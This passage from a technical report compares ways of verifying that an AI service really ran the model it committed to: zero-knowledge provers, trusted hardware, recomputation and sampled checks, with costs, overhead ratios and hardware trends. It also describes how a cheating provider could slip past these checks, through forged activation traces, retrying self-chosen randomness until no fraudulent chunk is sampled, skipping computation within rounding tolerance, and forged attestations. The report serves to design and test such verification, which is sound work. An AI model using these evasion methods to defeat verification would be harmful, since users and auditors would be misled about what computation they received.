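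This is decent evidence that closely related models leave different traces, but the base and chat versions cost the same to run, so it does not cover the swaps that save the most money. A smaller model has fewer neurons or layers, so its real trace does not fit the committed network, and a provider that used one would have to forge a trace. A heavily quantized copy does fit, and nobody has measured how much its trace differs from the original's. The client also has to allow for rounding by an honest provider. If activations are stored in a common 8-bit format, rounding can move a value near 1 by about 0.06, several times the gap found in the first block.

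Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces. They searched for activations that would lead Llama 2 to a chosen output, and after 3.5 million path checks the closest forgery was off by 0.373. In a harder test for the protocol, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to match, and the smallest gap fell to 0.031. As in the tests of TAO, two nearly tied tokens would have been a much easier target.

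A theoretical result calls for caution about any check that accepts small errors at each layer. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows how to rebuild any network so that it behaves as before, but rounding-sized errors in its layers can steer the output almost anywhere within a set range. The attacker would first have to get the rebuilt network committed, which is realistic if the developer is under suspicion. The result does not show that ordinary networks are this fragile.

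### Sampling parts of a proof

Each path also reveals up to 786,000 of the model's weights, or about one in 8,500. Because the paths are random, 8,500 checks would expose roughly 63% of the model and 26,000 checks about 95%. The method therefore suits only open models or trusted auditors, unless the provider hides the openings inside a zero-knowledge proof. Anchuri and colleagues suggest this but have not built it.

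Two later systems combine random sampling with proofs. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a model into chunks, commit to the values at every boundary, and prove only some of the chunks. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, they proved five of 163 chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random. Generating the proof took 1,259 seconds on a large CPU server, and checking it took 46 seconds. The text was limited to eight tokens, and running the model in integer arithmetic took at least 13 hours. If exactly one of the 161 inner chunks is false, three random draws have a 1.9% chance of finding it.

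Whether sampling chunks beats sampling whole requests depends on how many chunks a cheating provider falsifies. On the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47, and would catch a single false chunk 11% of the time. With the same proving time, a provider could fully prove 22% of its requests and catch 22% of such frauds. Sampling chunks works better if most of them are false, as they would be if the provider swapped the model, because almost any sample would then include a false chunk.

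The random number has to come from outside the provider. If the provider derives it by hashing its own commitment, it can falsify a value, see which chunks it would have to prove, and try again until the selected chunks don't include the fraud. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per try on GPT-2. With the 70B settings, the first try would nearly always succeed. The random-path protocol has the same weakness, so only the client who chose the number can trust its evidence, whereas anyone can check a FlashProve proof.

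*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is separate from Anthropic's project despite its name, draws many more samples to guard against repeated attempts to cheat. By default, the system accepts a reply if less than half of the computation is bad. If half or more is bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 1 in 2^105. Even after 2^64 attempts, a provider would have less than a 1 in 2^40 chance of succeeding. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% requires 691 samples instead of 105 in each of three categories, which multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

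Song's design is attractive because the provider can keep its ordinary floating-point software. The prover records the actual inputs to each operation, including 8-bit numbers, and allows only for that operation's rounding. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix multiplication fell outside the permitted range. The proofs are still slow. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time with a reduced number of samples, longer than zkLLM took for a model more than ten times as large. Song has also not yet proved that this version of the prover keeps the weights secret.

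### Verification from private inference

Pal and colleagues use a different kind of secrecy, in which the provider cannot see the prompt, so the user can hide tests in it. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions. These come from a public list for which a trusted party has already computed the correct model's scores. The attention settings keep the extra tokens from influencing the real prompt. The provider processes all the tokens without knowing which are tests, and the user compares the three tokens' scores with those on the list.

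The scores identify a model precisely. Honest runs on different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9 across all scores combined. A single step of further training produced the smallest difference for a changed model, 471, and 8-bit copies differed by at least 3,499. These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the margin for detecting quantization is far wider than TOPLOC's or DiFR's. The list holds the right model's full scores for every possible test, so the user can compare thousands of numbers.

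A provider could still skip some of the real tokens. With 128 real tokens and three tests, skipping one token at random goes unnoticed 98% of the time. To catch this, a second version has the user mix one of 100 secret patterns into the prompt, and a small program tries to recognize the pattern in the output at every position. A provider that skips a position has a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. But the program recognizes the pattern correctly only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent and all 128 positions had to match, the user would wrongly reject 72% of honest replies. Accepting a few mismatches would fix these false rejections, but it would also let the provider skip a few tokens again.

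If the user already runs inference privately, the check adds little work: three extra tokens on a 128-token prompt add about 2%. Keeping the data private takes far more computation. Pal and colleagues used secure multi-party computation, in which two servers calculate together, each holding half of the data in a form that is meaningless on its own. Generating one token with Llama 2 7B took 22 seconds on an A100, thousands of times slower than normal. The method fails if the two servers share their halves.

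Their comparison with zkLLM also overstates their advantage. For a 100-token reply, they report 2,260 seconds for the private method and 35,860 for zkLLM, but the zkLLM figure assumes a new proof for every token. A system that proves the finished reply in one pass, as DeepProve does, would take about 370 seconds at zkLLM's speed per pass, making it about six times faster than the private method.

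A TEE can provide this secrecy with much less overhead, which Pal and colleagues estimate at 5 to 10%. The hidden tokens would then expose an operator who changed the model but could not read the prompts. They would not expose an operator who forged an attestation and ran the user's request on an unprotected machine, because that operator could see which tokens were tests.

### A TEE with occasional zero-knowledge checks

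*Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, by Chan and colleagues at DGrid AI, combines three methods. A TEE signs each answer, which the user can accept within about half a second. Challengers can then dispute the answer as they would in opML. The provider must also produce a zero-knowledge proof for a random sample of about 1% of answers. A provider that broke the TEE would still risk losing its deposit.

In simulation, the design reached 99% of the throughput of an ordinary service at $0.07 per query, but both figures conflict with the simulation's own assumptions. The 99% reflects only the 1% rate of checks, while the simulation assumes that the TEE slows the GPU by 15 to 20%, which leaves at most 85%. The $0.07 consists of 5 cents for publishing data on a blockchain and 2 cents for checking the TEE's signature. It leaves out verifying zero-knowledge proofs on the blockchain, which costs $45 per proof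 and would add an average of 45 cents per query if done for 1% of queries. The reported average wait of 0.8 seconds is also too low, because proofs that take 1,200 seconds for 1% of queries add 12 seconds to the average.

The costs would be lower if the protocol randomly selected 1% of batches and then one query from each, as its pseudocode specifies. With 100 queries per batch, the proofs would add less than half a cent per query. But only one answer in 10,000 would get a proof, so a provider could give about 30,000 false answers before it had a 95% chance of being caught by the proofs alone.

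Backing up a TEE with random checks is sound, since an attack that forges attestations doesn't help fool a proof. But proofs are an awkward choice for the second layer because the TEE would have to serve the integer model that the prover can handle. Rerunning requests avoids this constraint and takes far less compute. If the TEE uses 3 percentage points of a 10% budget, the remaining 7 points cover proofs of about one request in 1,000 at FlashProve's ratio of 72, or reruns of about one in 11 at a ratio of 0.77. For a closed model, the rerun would again need an outside auditor with access to the weights.

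## The methods compared on one cost scale

To split a budget between methods, a provider needs their costs in the same units, either the overhead ratio r or dollars of verification per million tokens. The dollar figure does not depend on how efficiently the provider serves its model.

### From proving speed to dollars

Spheron, a GPU cloud, rented out H100s for $2.64 an hour on 29 November 2026. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 proves

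110 × 3,600 = 396,000 tokens an hour,

so a million tokens cost

$2.64 / 0.396 = $6.67.

Proving a 1,024-token request costs about 0.7 cents in a batch of 24. Proving it alone costs six times as much, or about $42 per million tokens. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and adds a one-time cost of $1.72.

These rates count every token in the window, but each proof in the main test certified only the first output token after the prompt, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). In a second test, each proof checked every token of a stored reply and took no measurably longer. The H100 proved 39.1 reply tokens a second, which comes to $18.76 per million. However, Solberg notes that checking a whole reply this way applies a looser criterion than greedy decoding.

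Solberg's own system, Sable, costs $15.70 per million tokens for one 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B, at $2.50 an hour for its GPU. Proving four such sequences together lowers this to $10.70. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens costs $16.90 per million, so quadrupling the context adds only $1.20. At 53 tokens a second, Attestable costs $13.80 per million on a rented H100. Xia and colleagues list that rate for a batch of one, so Attestable might gain from batching as FlashProve did. They list its proofs at 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes.

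The three systems cost similar amounts per active parameter. For each billion active parameters, FlashProve costs about 41 cents per million tokens, Attestable 45, and Sable 33 to 52. These figures give a rough way to price proofs for other models, but the estimate can be badly wrong for small mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B, yet Sable costs $14.40 per million tokens for it. Solberg explains that this is partly because the work on attention and on the commitment to all the weights does not shrink with the number of experts in use.

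The earlier systems are far more expensive. zkLLM takes 109 GPU-hours per million prompt tokens for its 13-billion-parameter model. For GPT-2, DeepProve takes 96 server-hours per million tokens and zkAgent takes 83. Even at a dollar an hour, all three would cost more than $80 per million tokens.

### The cost of serving a token

Sun confirms that Anthropic's ratios of 72 and 94 are both proving time divided by vLLM's prefill time alone. vLLM processes 8,000 to 10,000 prompt tokens a second on each H100, which at the same rent costs 7 to 9 cents per million tokens.

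Karvonen and colleagues estimate that reply tokens cost three to five times as much as prompt tokens, but the ratio can be lower in large installations. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 prompt tokens and 13,386 reply tokens a second per GPU, a ratio of about two. vLLM's developers measured 26,200 and 10,100, a ratio of 2.6.

The average request has 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 reply tokens. If prefill runs at 8,000 tokens a second and decode at one-fifth to one-half that speed, the request takes 0.83 to 1.05 seconds on an H100. Serving then costs 10 to 13 cents per million tokens, and 12 cents is a reasonable middle value. Proving the same tokens would take 51 to 85 times as long as serving them, somewhat less than the published 72 to 94 times. Rerunning them would take 0.71 to 0.91 times as long as serving them.

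Published serving costs provide a check on the 12 cents. SemiAnalysis puts DeepSeek R1 at $0.21 to $0.54 per million tokens on H200 GPUs, depending on how fast each user receives text. R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, roughly twice as many as Maverick, so the low end of that range fits well with the 12 cents.

SemiAnalysis' figures imply $1.22 per H200-hour, which is closer to an owner's cost than to a rental price. Mixing the two distorts the comparison. At FlashProve's speed per active parameter, an H100 would prove about 48 tokens of R1 a second. At Spheron's rent, that would cost $15 per million tokens, which is 71 times the $0.21. At $1.22 an hour, it would cost $7, a ratio of 33. The ratio falls to 13 at the fastest service speed. These ratios assume that proving R1's longer requests costs no more per token.

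How a provider runs its servers can change r more than the choice among the three leading provers does. In one configuration tested by SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The proof takes the same computation at either speed, so a ratio of 60 at the slower setting would be about 2 at the faster one. vLLM (2026) reports a much higher output of 25,000 tokens a second per GB200 for Qwen3.5, whose 397-billion-parameter version has as many active parameters as Maverick. Proving with FlashProve on an H100 would take about 227 times as much GPU time as inference at that rate, although a GB200 costs more per hour.

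### The price of a token

The price customers pay must also cover training, staff, idle machines and profit. Willison (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at $0.20 per million prompt tokens and $1.20 per million reply tokens. At those prices, the average request costs 0.18 cents, or $0.30 per million tokens overall. A FlashProve proof, at $6.67 per million tokens, would cost 22 times as much as the answer.

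Flagship models charge more. Suppose one asks $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million reply tokens. The average request then costs 4.2 cents, or $7 per million tokens overall, slightly more than the proof. If that model cost 12 cents per million to serve, its price would be 58 times its serving cost. Proving can therefore cost dozens of times as much as serving and still come close to the price, because the seller's markup is about as large as the prover's overhead:

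cost of proof / price = r × (cost of serving / price).

The comparison favors the proof, however, because $6.67 is the cost of a proof for a model with about 17 billion active parameters, and a flagship may well use more. At 41 cents per billion, proving a model with 100 billion active parameters would cost $41 per million tokens, almost six times the assumed price. Its serving cost would also be higher, so r might hardly change.

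### The comparison

In the table, M marks a measured figure, S a simulated one and D one derived from other figures. The dollar amounts for FlashProve and Sable are for the models they proved. The other dollar amounts are r times a serving cost of 12 cents per million tokens. The second-to-last column lists what a checker has to trust besides the commitment to the right model and the checking software.

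| Method | r today | Checking everything, per million tokens | Added cost, checking 1 in 1,000 | Delay | Data per request | Largest model shown | Who must be trusted | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72–94 (M) | $6.67 (D) | 7–9% (D) | 1–4 minutes (M) | 19 MB (M) | 400B, 17B active (M) | Nobody else | Provider |
| Sable | 41–90 (M) | $11–17 (D) | 4–9% (D) | 1.5–7 minutes (M) | 141–362 MB (M) | 32B (M) | Nobody else | Provider, but proofs leak them |
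| TEE, patched software | 0.01–0.17 (M) | $0.001–0.02 (D) | 1–17%, as for all requests (M) | None | About 0.1 kB, plus attestation (D) | 397B, 17B active (M) | Chip maker, machine's operator, code auditors | Provider |
| TAO | About 1 (D) | $0.12 (D) | 0.4% (D) | Hours to 7 days (D) | Hashes, more in a dispute | 8B (M) | One honest challenger, most of a committee | Provider, challengers, committee |
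| Verde | About 3 (D) | $0.36 (D) | 98% (D) | A second full run | Hashes | 8B (M) | One of two providers | Both providers |
| TOPLOC or DiFR | 0.7–0.9 (D) | $0.09–0.11 (D) | 0.07–0.09% (D) | About a second (D) | 24 kB log (D) | 70B (M) | The checker | Provider and checker |
| Random path | 0.01–0.4 (D) | $0.001–0.05 (D) | About 0.1% (D) | Under a second (D) | 3.4 MB (D) | 7B (M) | Nobody else, but the guarantee is partly experimental | Provider, but checks leak them |
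| TEE with random proofs | 0.18–0.25 before proofs (S) | $6.70 (D) | 25–34% (D) | Half a second for a provisional answer (S) | Signature, plus any proof | Simulation only | Chip maker, except where a proof exists | Provider and challengers |

Sampling barely helps two of the methods, TEEs and Verde. A provider has to decide whether to run a request inside a TEE before it generates the answer, so if it protected only some requests, it would know which ones were safe to cheat on. Verde's slow arithmetic applies to every request. TAO's 0.4% figure holds only for a provider that already serves in 32-bit arithmetic.

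The delays for FlashProve and Sable exclude waiting for a free prover. 孙 points out that with a delay of even a few minutes, a user may receive a malicious reply before the proof exposes it, and nobody can take back leaked information.

### Which methods pass today

Only TEEs meet the limit for default use, r ≤ 0.1, on a large model, and only with patched software and suitable workloads. The best evidence is NVIDIA's test of Qwen3.5-397B, where r never exceeded 0.08. The random-path check could meet the limit on a server that mostly runs decode, but nobody has shown it on a language model with more than 7 billion parameters. For recomputation, r is seven to nine times the limit, and for FlashProve it is 700 to 900 times the limit.

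**Opt-in use** requires r ≤ 1. TEEs pass easily, recomputation passes for most ordinary requests, TAO is borderline, and Verde fails. Proofs fail by a wide margin when measured by the provider's cost. But if a provider charged for the proof at cost and kept its markup on the answer, a buyer of the flagship in the example would still pay less than double, as long as the model had no more active parameters than Maverick.

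For some purchases, the absolute cost matters more than the ratio. According to 孙, Anthropic suggests that a developer could prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens checking a software patch without finding a flaw. At today's rate the proofs would cost about $7, far less than an hour of a security expert's time. But FlashProve would have to split the work into nearly a thousand separate windows, each too small to hold much of a program.

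**Sampled use, p·r ≤ 0.1.** At one request in 1,000, recomputation, TAO and the random-path check are well under the limit. FlashProve also passes if only proving is counted. Its r of 72 to 94 adds 7.2 to 9.4%, which leaves 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points for everything else. Switching to integer serving, which seems to double the GPU time in Solberg's case, would exceed that margin many times over.

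Several technical limits also stand in the way:

- FlashProve accepts 1,024 tokens, whereas the median input in SemiAnalysis' recordings of real coding agents is 140,000. Sable and Attestable reach about 16,000, and Sable ran out of GPU memory at 32,000.
- FlashProve's integer model picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, Solberg reports. At either rate, hardly any long reply would match throughout.
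- FlashProve cannot verify randomly sampled replies. It also accepts a reply that the provider cut short, treating it as a complete shorter one.

Sable handles sampling and stopping, but it exposes the weights.

Caching raises r far more with coding agents than in ordinary chats. SemiAnalysis puts the theoretical median share of reusable input at 99.2%. At that share, a request with 140,000 input tokens has only about 1,100 new ones. If the model writes 500 more, serving the request takes about 0.4 seconds at the H100 rates above, while rerunning it from the start takes 17.6 seconds. That makes r about 45. FlashProve's window is too short for this request, but if it were long enough, its ratio would be above 3,000. Proving one such request in 1,000 would then more than quadruple the provider's costs.

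Checking a whole session in one pass avoids most of this. Recomputation then requires a complete log of the session. A proof requires either fitting hundreds of thousands of tokens into one window or linking many proofs together, and no published system has done either at this length.

### Fingerprints, rounding and the cost of checking

All the methods depend on fixing the model in advance, through a commitment, a hash in the attestation evidence or a trusted copy of the weights. This adds very little overhead, but the checker still relies on someone to link the commitment, hash or copy to the model's public name.

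The methods differ more in how they handle rounding. FlashProve and Sable need an integer model, while TEEs work with the provider's existing software. TAO, TOPLOC and DiFR allow small numerical differences, so a provider could cheat without being caught if the effect stays within that tolerance.

Song measured how much computing a cheating provider could save while staying within a tolerance designed for FlashProve-Next. The simulated cheat skipped the parts of a long text that had almost no influence on the next token. With perfect knowledge of which parts to skip, it saved 12 to 15% of the computing for Qwen3-4B at 4,096 tokens, and 52 to 55% at 32,768. Real cheats lack that knowledge and would save less. Honest providers can also fall outside a tolerance. With one of PyTorch's default settings, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows from a small model fell outside the permitted range, some by a factor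 of 31. Correcting the arithmetic reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%, but the first version of Song's software for recording intermediate values reduced it by 53 to 85%.

Checking a proof is cheap only compared with making it. FlashProve's verifier needs 21 seconds on one processor thread for 1,024 tokens. At an assumed 3 cents per thread-hour, this comes to 17 cents per million tokens, more than the 12 cents it costs to serve them. The proofs for a million tokens also take up 18 gigabytes, which would cost about 90 cents to send at an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte. Both costs are negligible if only one request in 1,000 is proved, but a service that proved every request would have to pay them even if proving were free.

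### Cheap methods need trust or access to the weights

A proof, unlike a TEE, doesn't require trusting the chip maker or whoever controls the machine, but its overhead is hundreds of times higher. Recomputation also avoids trusting the chip, with 60 to 80 times less overhead than FlashProve, but the checker must hold a copy of the model. The random-path check has even lower overhead, but it reveals the weights piece by piece. FlashProve is the only method in the table that keeps the weights secret without relying on protected hardware, and its overhead is the highest after Sable's.

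Secrecy does not seem to be what makes proofs expensive. Sable hides nothing, yet for dense models it costs about as much per active parameter as FlashProve. A developer willing to publish the weights therefore saves little by choosing a proof that reveals them, but a great deal by letting others rerun the model. For an open model, a proof mainly helps checkers who have no machine large enough to run the model.

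TAO and Verde fit the pattern less well because they require other parties to hold the weights but still cost at least as much as a plain rerun. The extra cost comes from settling disputes without a referee who can run the whole model.

A member of the public who uses a closed model has the fewest options. Song notes that such users cannot rerun anything because they lack the weights, the hidden instructions and usually the seed. Without an outside auditor, they can use only TEEs or proofs. Song rejects TEEs because they shift trust to the chip's vendor and tie the provider to particular GPUs, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. But TEEs already work on models of 397 billion parameters with prompts of several thousand tokens, at less than a tenth of the cost of inference. The only proof system that hides the weights of a comparably large model stops at 1,024 tokens.

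## How fast each cost is falling, and why

The dollar cost of checking a million tokens falls whenever a new GPU does more checking per dollar of rent. The overhead ratio r compares checking with inference, so it falls only if checking speeds up more than inference does. All three tests of whether checking is cheap enough use r, so cheaper chips alone may not change the result of any of them.

### Dollars and ratios can move in opposite directions

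A comparison by SemiAnalysis shows how much the two measures can differ. An H200 serving DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second per user produces 1,591 tokens a second, and a B200 produces 4,852, or 3.05 times as many. The B200 costs about 1.42 times as much per hour, so the cost of a million tokens falls from 21 cents to 10 cents.

If a provider also moves its prover from H200s to B200s, the proof has to run 1.42 times as fast to cost the same in dollars, and 3.05 times as fast to keep r the same. If it runs twice as fast, the proof becomes 29% cheaper, but r rises by half. The B200's serving advantage is smaller when users want faster replies. At 128 tokens a second per user, it serves only 1.7 times as many tokens as an H200.

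Better serving software also raises r. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes software changes that made Maverick, the model FlashProve proves, four times as fast for a single user on the same Blackwell hardware. An eight-GPU Blackwell server reached a peak of 72,000 tokens a second, or 9,000 per GPU, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* (2025). If these were reply tokens, proving them with FlashProve on an H100 would take about 81 times as much GPU time as generating them, compared with an estimated 14 to 31 times for reply tokens generated on an H100 server.

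### What new chips speed up

Inference does most of its arithmetic on a GPU's tensor units, which are built for small, fast multiplications, while most provers do exact integer arithmetic on the ordinary units. NVIDIA's published specifications, rounded here and given in trillions of operations a second, show which kind of work has sped up most.

| GPU | Fastest floating-point format on tensor units | 8-bit integers on tensor units | 32-bit floating point on ordinary units | Memory, terabytes a second |
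|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 624 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 1,979 | 67 | 3.35 |
| B200 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 4,500 | 75 | 8 |
| Rubin | 50,000 (4-bit) | 250 | 130 | 22 |

From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed in the fastest inference format rises 25-fold, while the speed of the ordinary units doubles. Ordinary integer arithmetic, which matters more to provers, became only about 1.7 times as fast from the A100 to the H100, a smaller gain than the table suggests. Real services gain less than the peak speeds imply, partly because decode depends on memory, which became only 6.6 times as fast from the H100 to Rubin. Memory also limits some parts of a prover, so those parts will benefit from faster memory too.

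The 8-bit integer column is the most worrying for proofs. NVIDIA sharply cut 8-bit integer speed, first on the B300 and then on Rubin, to make room for 4-bit floating point. A prover that relies on 8-bit integer multiplication would run slower on Rubin unless its developers rewrote it.

They could instead do the integer arithmetic in 16-bit floating point. The common 16-bit format can hold every whole number up to 256 exactly, and a 32-bit running total can add up 256 products of 8-bit numbers without rounding. Rubin performs about 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, twice the H100's 8-bit integer speed. But a provider serving an integer model, as FlashProve and Sable require, would have to use the same workaround for its replies, and its peak speed in prefill would then be less than a tenth of what 4-bit floating point allows.

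### Proving speed from 2024 to 2026

To compare provers that handle different models, multiply the number of active parameters by the number of tokens proved per GPU-second. For zkLLM, whose 13-billion-parameter proof took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, this gives

13 billion × 2,048 / 803 = 33 billion.

The table applies the same formula to later systems. The doubling time is the number of months since zkLLM's release in April 2024, divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain.

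| System | Date | GPU | Rate, in billions | Gain over zkLLM | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | April 2024 | A100 | 33 | | |
| Attestable | August 2026 | H100 | 1,640 | 50 | 5.0 months |
| Sable | November 2026 | RTX PRO 6000 | 1,420 | 43 | 5.7 months |
| FlashProve, 24 requests | November 2026 | H100 | 1,890 | 57 | 5.3 months |
| FlashProve, one request | November 2026 | H100 | 296 | 9 | 9.8 months |

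The three leading systems each give a doubling time of five to six months, but all three estimates use the same starting point. Xia and colleagues ran a refactored public version of zkLLM and measured 47.8 seconds for one of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 25 minutes for the whole pass. Starting from that figure, FlashProve's gain would be about 200-fold and the doubling time would be four months. Xia and colleagues caution that their run does not replicate the original, because it used different software and a slower kind of A100.

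A different end point gives a much slower trend. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a committed model scores on texts that an auditor chooses after the commitment. The October 2026 system took 131 seconds on an A100 to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. That is a rate of 51 billion, only 1.5 times zkLLM's. This comparison understates the newer system's gain because short texts spread the fixed work on the weights over fewer tokens. Xia and colleagues measured a 1.42-fold drop in time each time the text halved. At that rate, zkLLM would need about 400 seconds for 512 tokens, and the newer system would be three times as fast. Even so, researchers using the same kind of GPU and a similar proof system made far less progress than the leaders.

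Some of the leaders' gain came from newer hardware. Ordinary integer arithmetic is 1.7 times as fast on an H100 as on an A100, and 8-bit integer multiplication on tensor units is 3.2 times as fast. FlashProve's remaining gain is 33-fold if the newer hardware sped up the prover by the smaller factor, and 18-fold if by the larger. Under these assumptions, the doubling time without the hardware gain is six to seven and a half months.

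The systems also prove different things. zkLLM leaves out the first and last steps of inference, Sable does not hide the weights, and FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens. The rate also ignores attention, whose computation grows faster than the length of the text. *Benchmarks Report*, a 2026 comparison of 15 general-purpose proof systems on a consumer computer, shows similar differences. Seven of the systems hid nothing, and six offered 96 to 100 bits of security instead of the usual 128. *Benchmarks Report* also says that teams tend to measure their own systems on powerful machines and compare them with outdated versions of rival systems.

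### How fast the ratio fell

The trend in r is harder to establish because nobody measured zkLLM against a well-tuned server. At half its peak speed, an A100 would need about 0.34 seconds for zkLLM's pass, so r would be about 2,400. At 14% of peak, the speed vLLM reached with Maverick on the H100, r would be about 660. FlashProve's r of 72 is therefore between 9 and 33 times lower, so r halved every six to ten months.

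A slow baseline can make the ratio of proving time to running time look much lower. Xia and colleagues report that proving one layer with zkLLM took 249 times as long as running it. The proof took 47.8 seconds, which implies that the ordinary run took 0.19 seconds, but an A100 could in theory finish that layer's matrix products in about 3 milliseconds.

For a steady trend, the relation between the speeds is simple. If proving speed doubles every T_p months and inference speed every T_i months, r halves every T_r months, where

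1/T_r = 1/T_p − 1/T_i.

If proving speed doubles every 5.3 months and inference speed doubles every year, r halves every nine and a half months. If inference speed instead takes two years to double, r halves every seven months. But if proving speed doubles only every 9.8 months, as the single-request figure suggests, and inference speed doubles every year, r takes more than four years to halve. A modest error in either trend can therefore cause a large error in a forecast.

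### Where a prover's time goes

Future gains depend on what makes proofs slow now. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues timed six provers: zkLLM and DeepProve, which cover inference; VeriLoRA and VeriDP, which prove training steps; and ZKTorch and Expander, which prove parts of a network. The team also timed seven kernels, the basic routines from which the provers are built, on an A100.

The slowest step varied by system and, in zkLLM, by text length. In zkLLM, opening the commitments took the most time for a 1,024-token text, at 36%. With 2,048 tokens, producing the witness (the record of all intermediate values) took the most, at 44%, and opening fell to about a quarter. Sumchecks took 80 to 85% of Expander's time, and committing to data took 56% of ZKTorch's.

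Each step's share of the proving time shifts partly because some steps take the same time regardless of the text's length. In VeriLoRA's proofs for a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds for any text between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds over the same range. This fits FlashProve's results, where larger batches helped a lot at first and then very little.

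Some proofs were too large for the GPU's memory, but moving data took at most 8% of the time wherever the study measured it. The proof for one training step of a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 gigabytes, so it didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte A100. It finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card. Newer GPUs have far more memory, which should help with longer texts even if it does little for speed.

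The kernel tests found different limits for different routines:

- Sumchecks used the A100's ordinary integer units at full capacity, but only 31 to 59% of its memory speed.
- Encoding the data for hash-based commitments used about three quarters of the memory speed.
- Lookups waited mostly for groups of threads to finish and synchronize.

The results also show that researchers can misidentify a bottleneck. *ZKProphet* (2025) analyzed the integer arithmetic behind two common GPU kernels and attributed the slowness of one of them to that arithmetic. This kernel, the number-theoretic transform, converts polynomials from one form to another. Xia and colleagues found that it used at most 17% of the integer capacity and was mainly waiting for memory access.

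On one server, four engineering changes to zkLLM reduced the total time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the program running between proofs saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate results on the GPU instead of writing them to disk saved 1.3. A method meant to speed up elliptic-curve sums added 1.3 seconds because the sums were too small to benefit. Producing the witness in integers added 2.2 seconds, although it had saved 4.8 on another server.

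The 57-fold gain since 2024 probably came from changing the design rather than tuning the old one. The leading systems, for example, chose different commitments and numbers that suit the hardware better. The results of four changes to one program make tuning an unlikely explanation, though they don't set a limit on what better engineering can do.

### Tensor units, custom chips and AI-written provers

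Using tensor units for proofs is the most direct way to keep up with inference. A tensor unit multiplies large numbers digit by digit. A 31-bit number has four 8-bit digits, so multiplying two of them takes 16 small products. A 255-bit number, the size zkLLM uses, has 32 digits, so it takes 1,024. Ordinary units then add up the products and take the remainder.

This arithmetic explains much of the interest in smaller primes. *Benchmarks Report* cites tests on Apple GPUs in which a 31-bit field had over 100 times the throughput of a roughly 254-bit field. Xia and colleagues report that TensorZKP, a 2026 prover that rewrites sumchecks and encoding as matrix products for tensor units, ran 36 times as fast as an earlier GPU prover. The tests used general circuits, not a language model.

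When one part of a proof gets faster, the other parts still take as long as before. Chimera, another GPU system in the same survey, made sumchecks eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Hashing could similarly limit hash-based proofs, since it consists of many small steps that don't fit matrix multiplication. In *GPU-Accelerated WHIR Proving on Apple Silicon*, the hashing kernel took about 58% of the GPU time and seemed close to the hardware's limit. Even if everything else took no time, that proof would be only 1.7 times as fast.

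A custom chip could speed up hashing as well. The survey by Xia and colleagues includes UniZK, which its developers report is 46 times as fast as a GPU. If FlashProve gained as much at the same hourly cost, its ratio of 72 would fall to about 1.6, still above the limit for opt-in use. FlashProve would probably gain less, because UniZK targets a different proof system. Only three of the 20 accelerators in the survey were tested on neural networks, all of them older image classifiers, and none of the 20 was built around lookups.

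Chips also take years to develop, and proof systems have changed their finite fields and commitment schemes within a few years, so a chip ordered for today's best prover may arrive after a better prover has appeared. Reusing AI chips avoids that risk. MORPH, which runs proof kernels on Google's TPUs, ran the number-theoretic transform up to ten times as fast as a GPU baseline and roughly matched the baseline on elliptic-curve sums.

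AI models may speed up this research by reducing the work needed to write and check new provers. Claude's work on FlashProve is one example, and Dalal describes a related case at the company Succinct in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Succinct's VEIL compiler makes certain hash-based proofs zero-knowledge with only about 3% more prover work. It relies on thirty pages of new mathematical arguments, and Claude wrote the main theorems in Lean.

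Faster development could shorten the doubling time, especially if AI can try many designs that human teams would not have time to build. But the same models can write faster serving software, which pushes r in the other direction. Proving can probably be improved more than inference, since people have spent much less effort on it.

### What Ethereum's record suggests

Ethereum, a blockchain, has a longer record of falling proof costs and more funding for the work. It adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and thousands of computers rerun each block to check it. A zero-knowledge proof would let them check it without rerunning it. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation reported that in about a year, the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost had fallen 45-fold, which means the cost halved every 2.2 months on average. By then, provers could handle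 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the foundation's target hardware.

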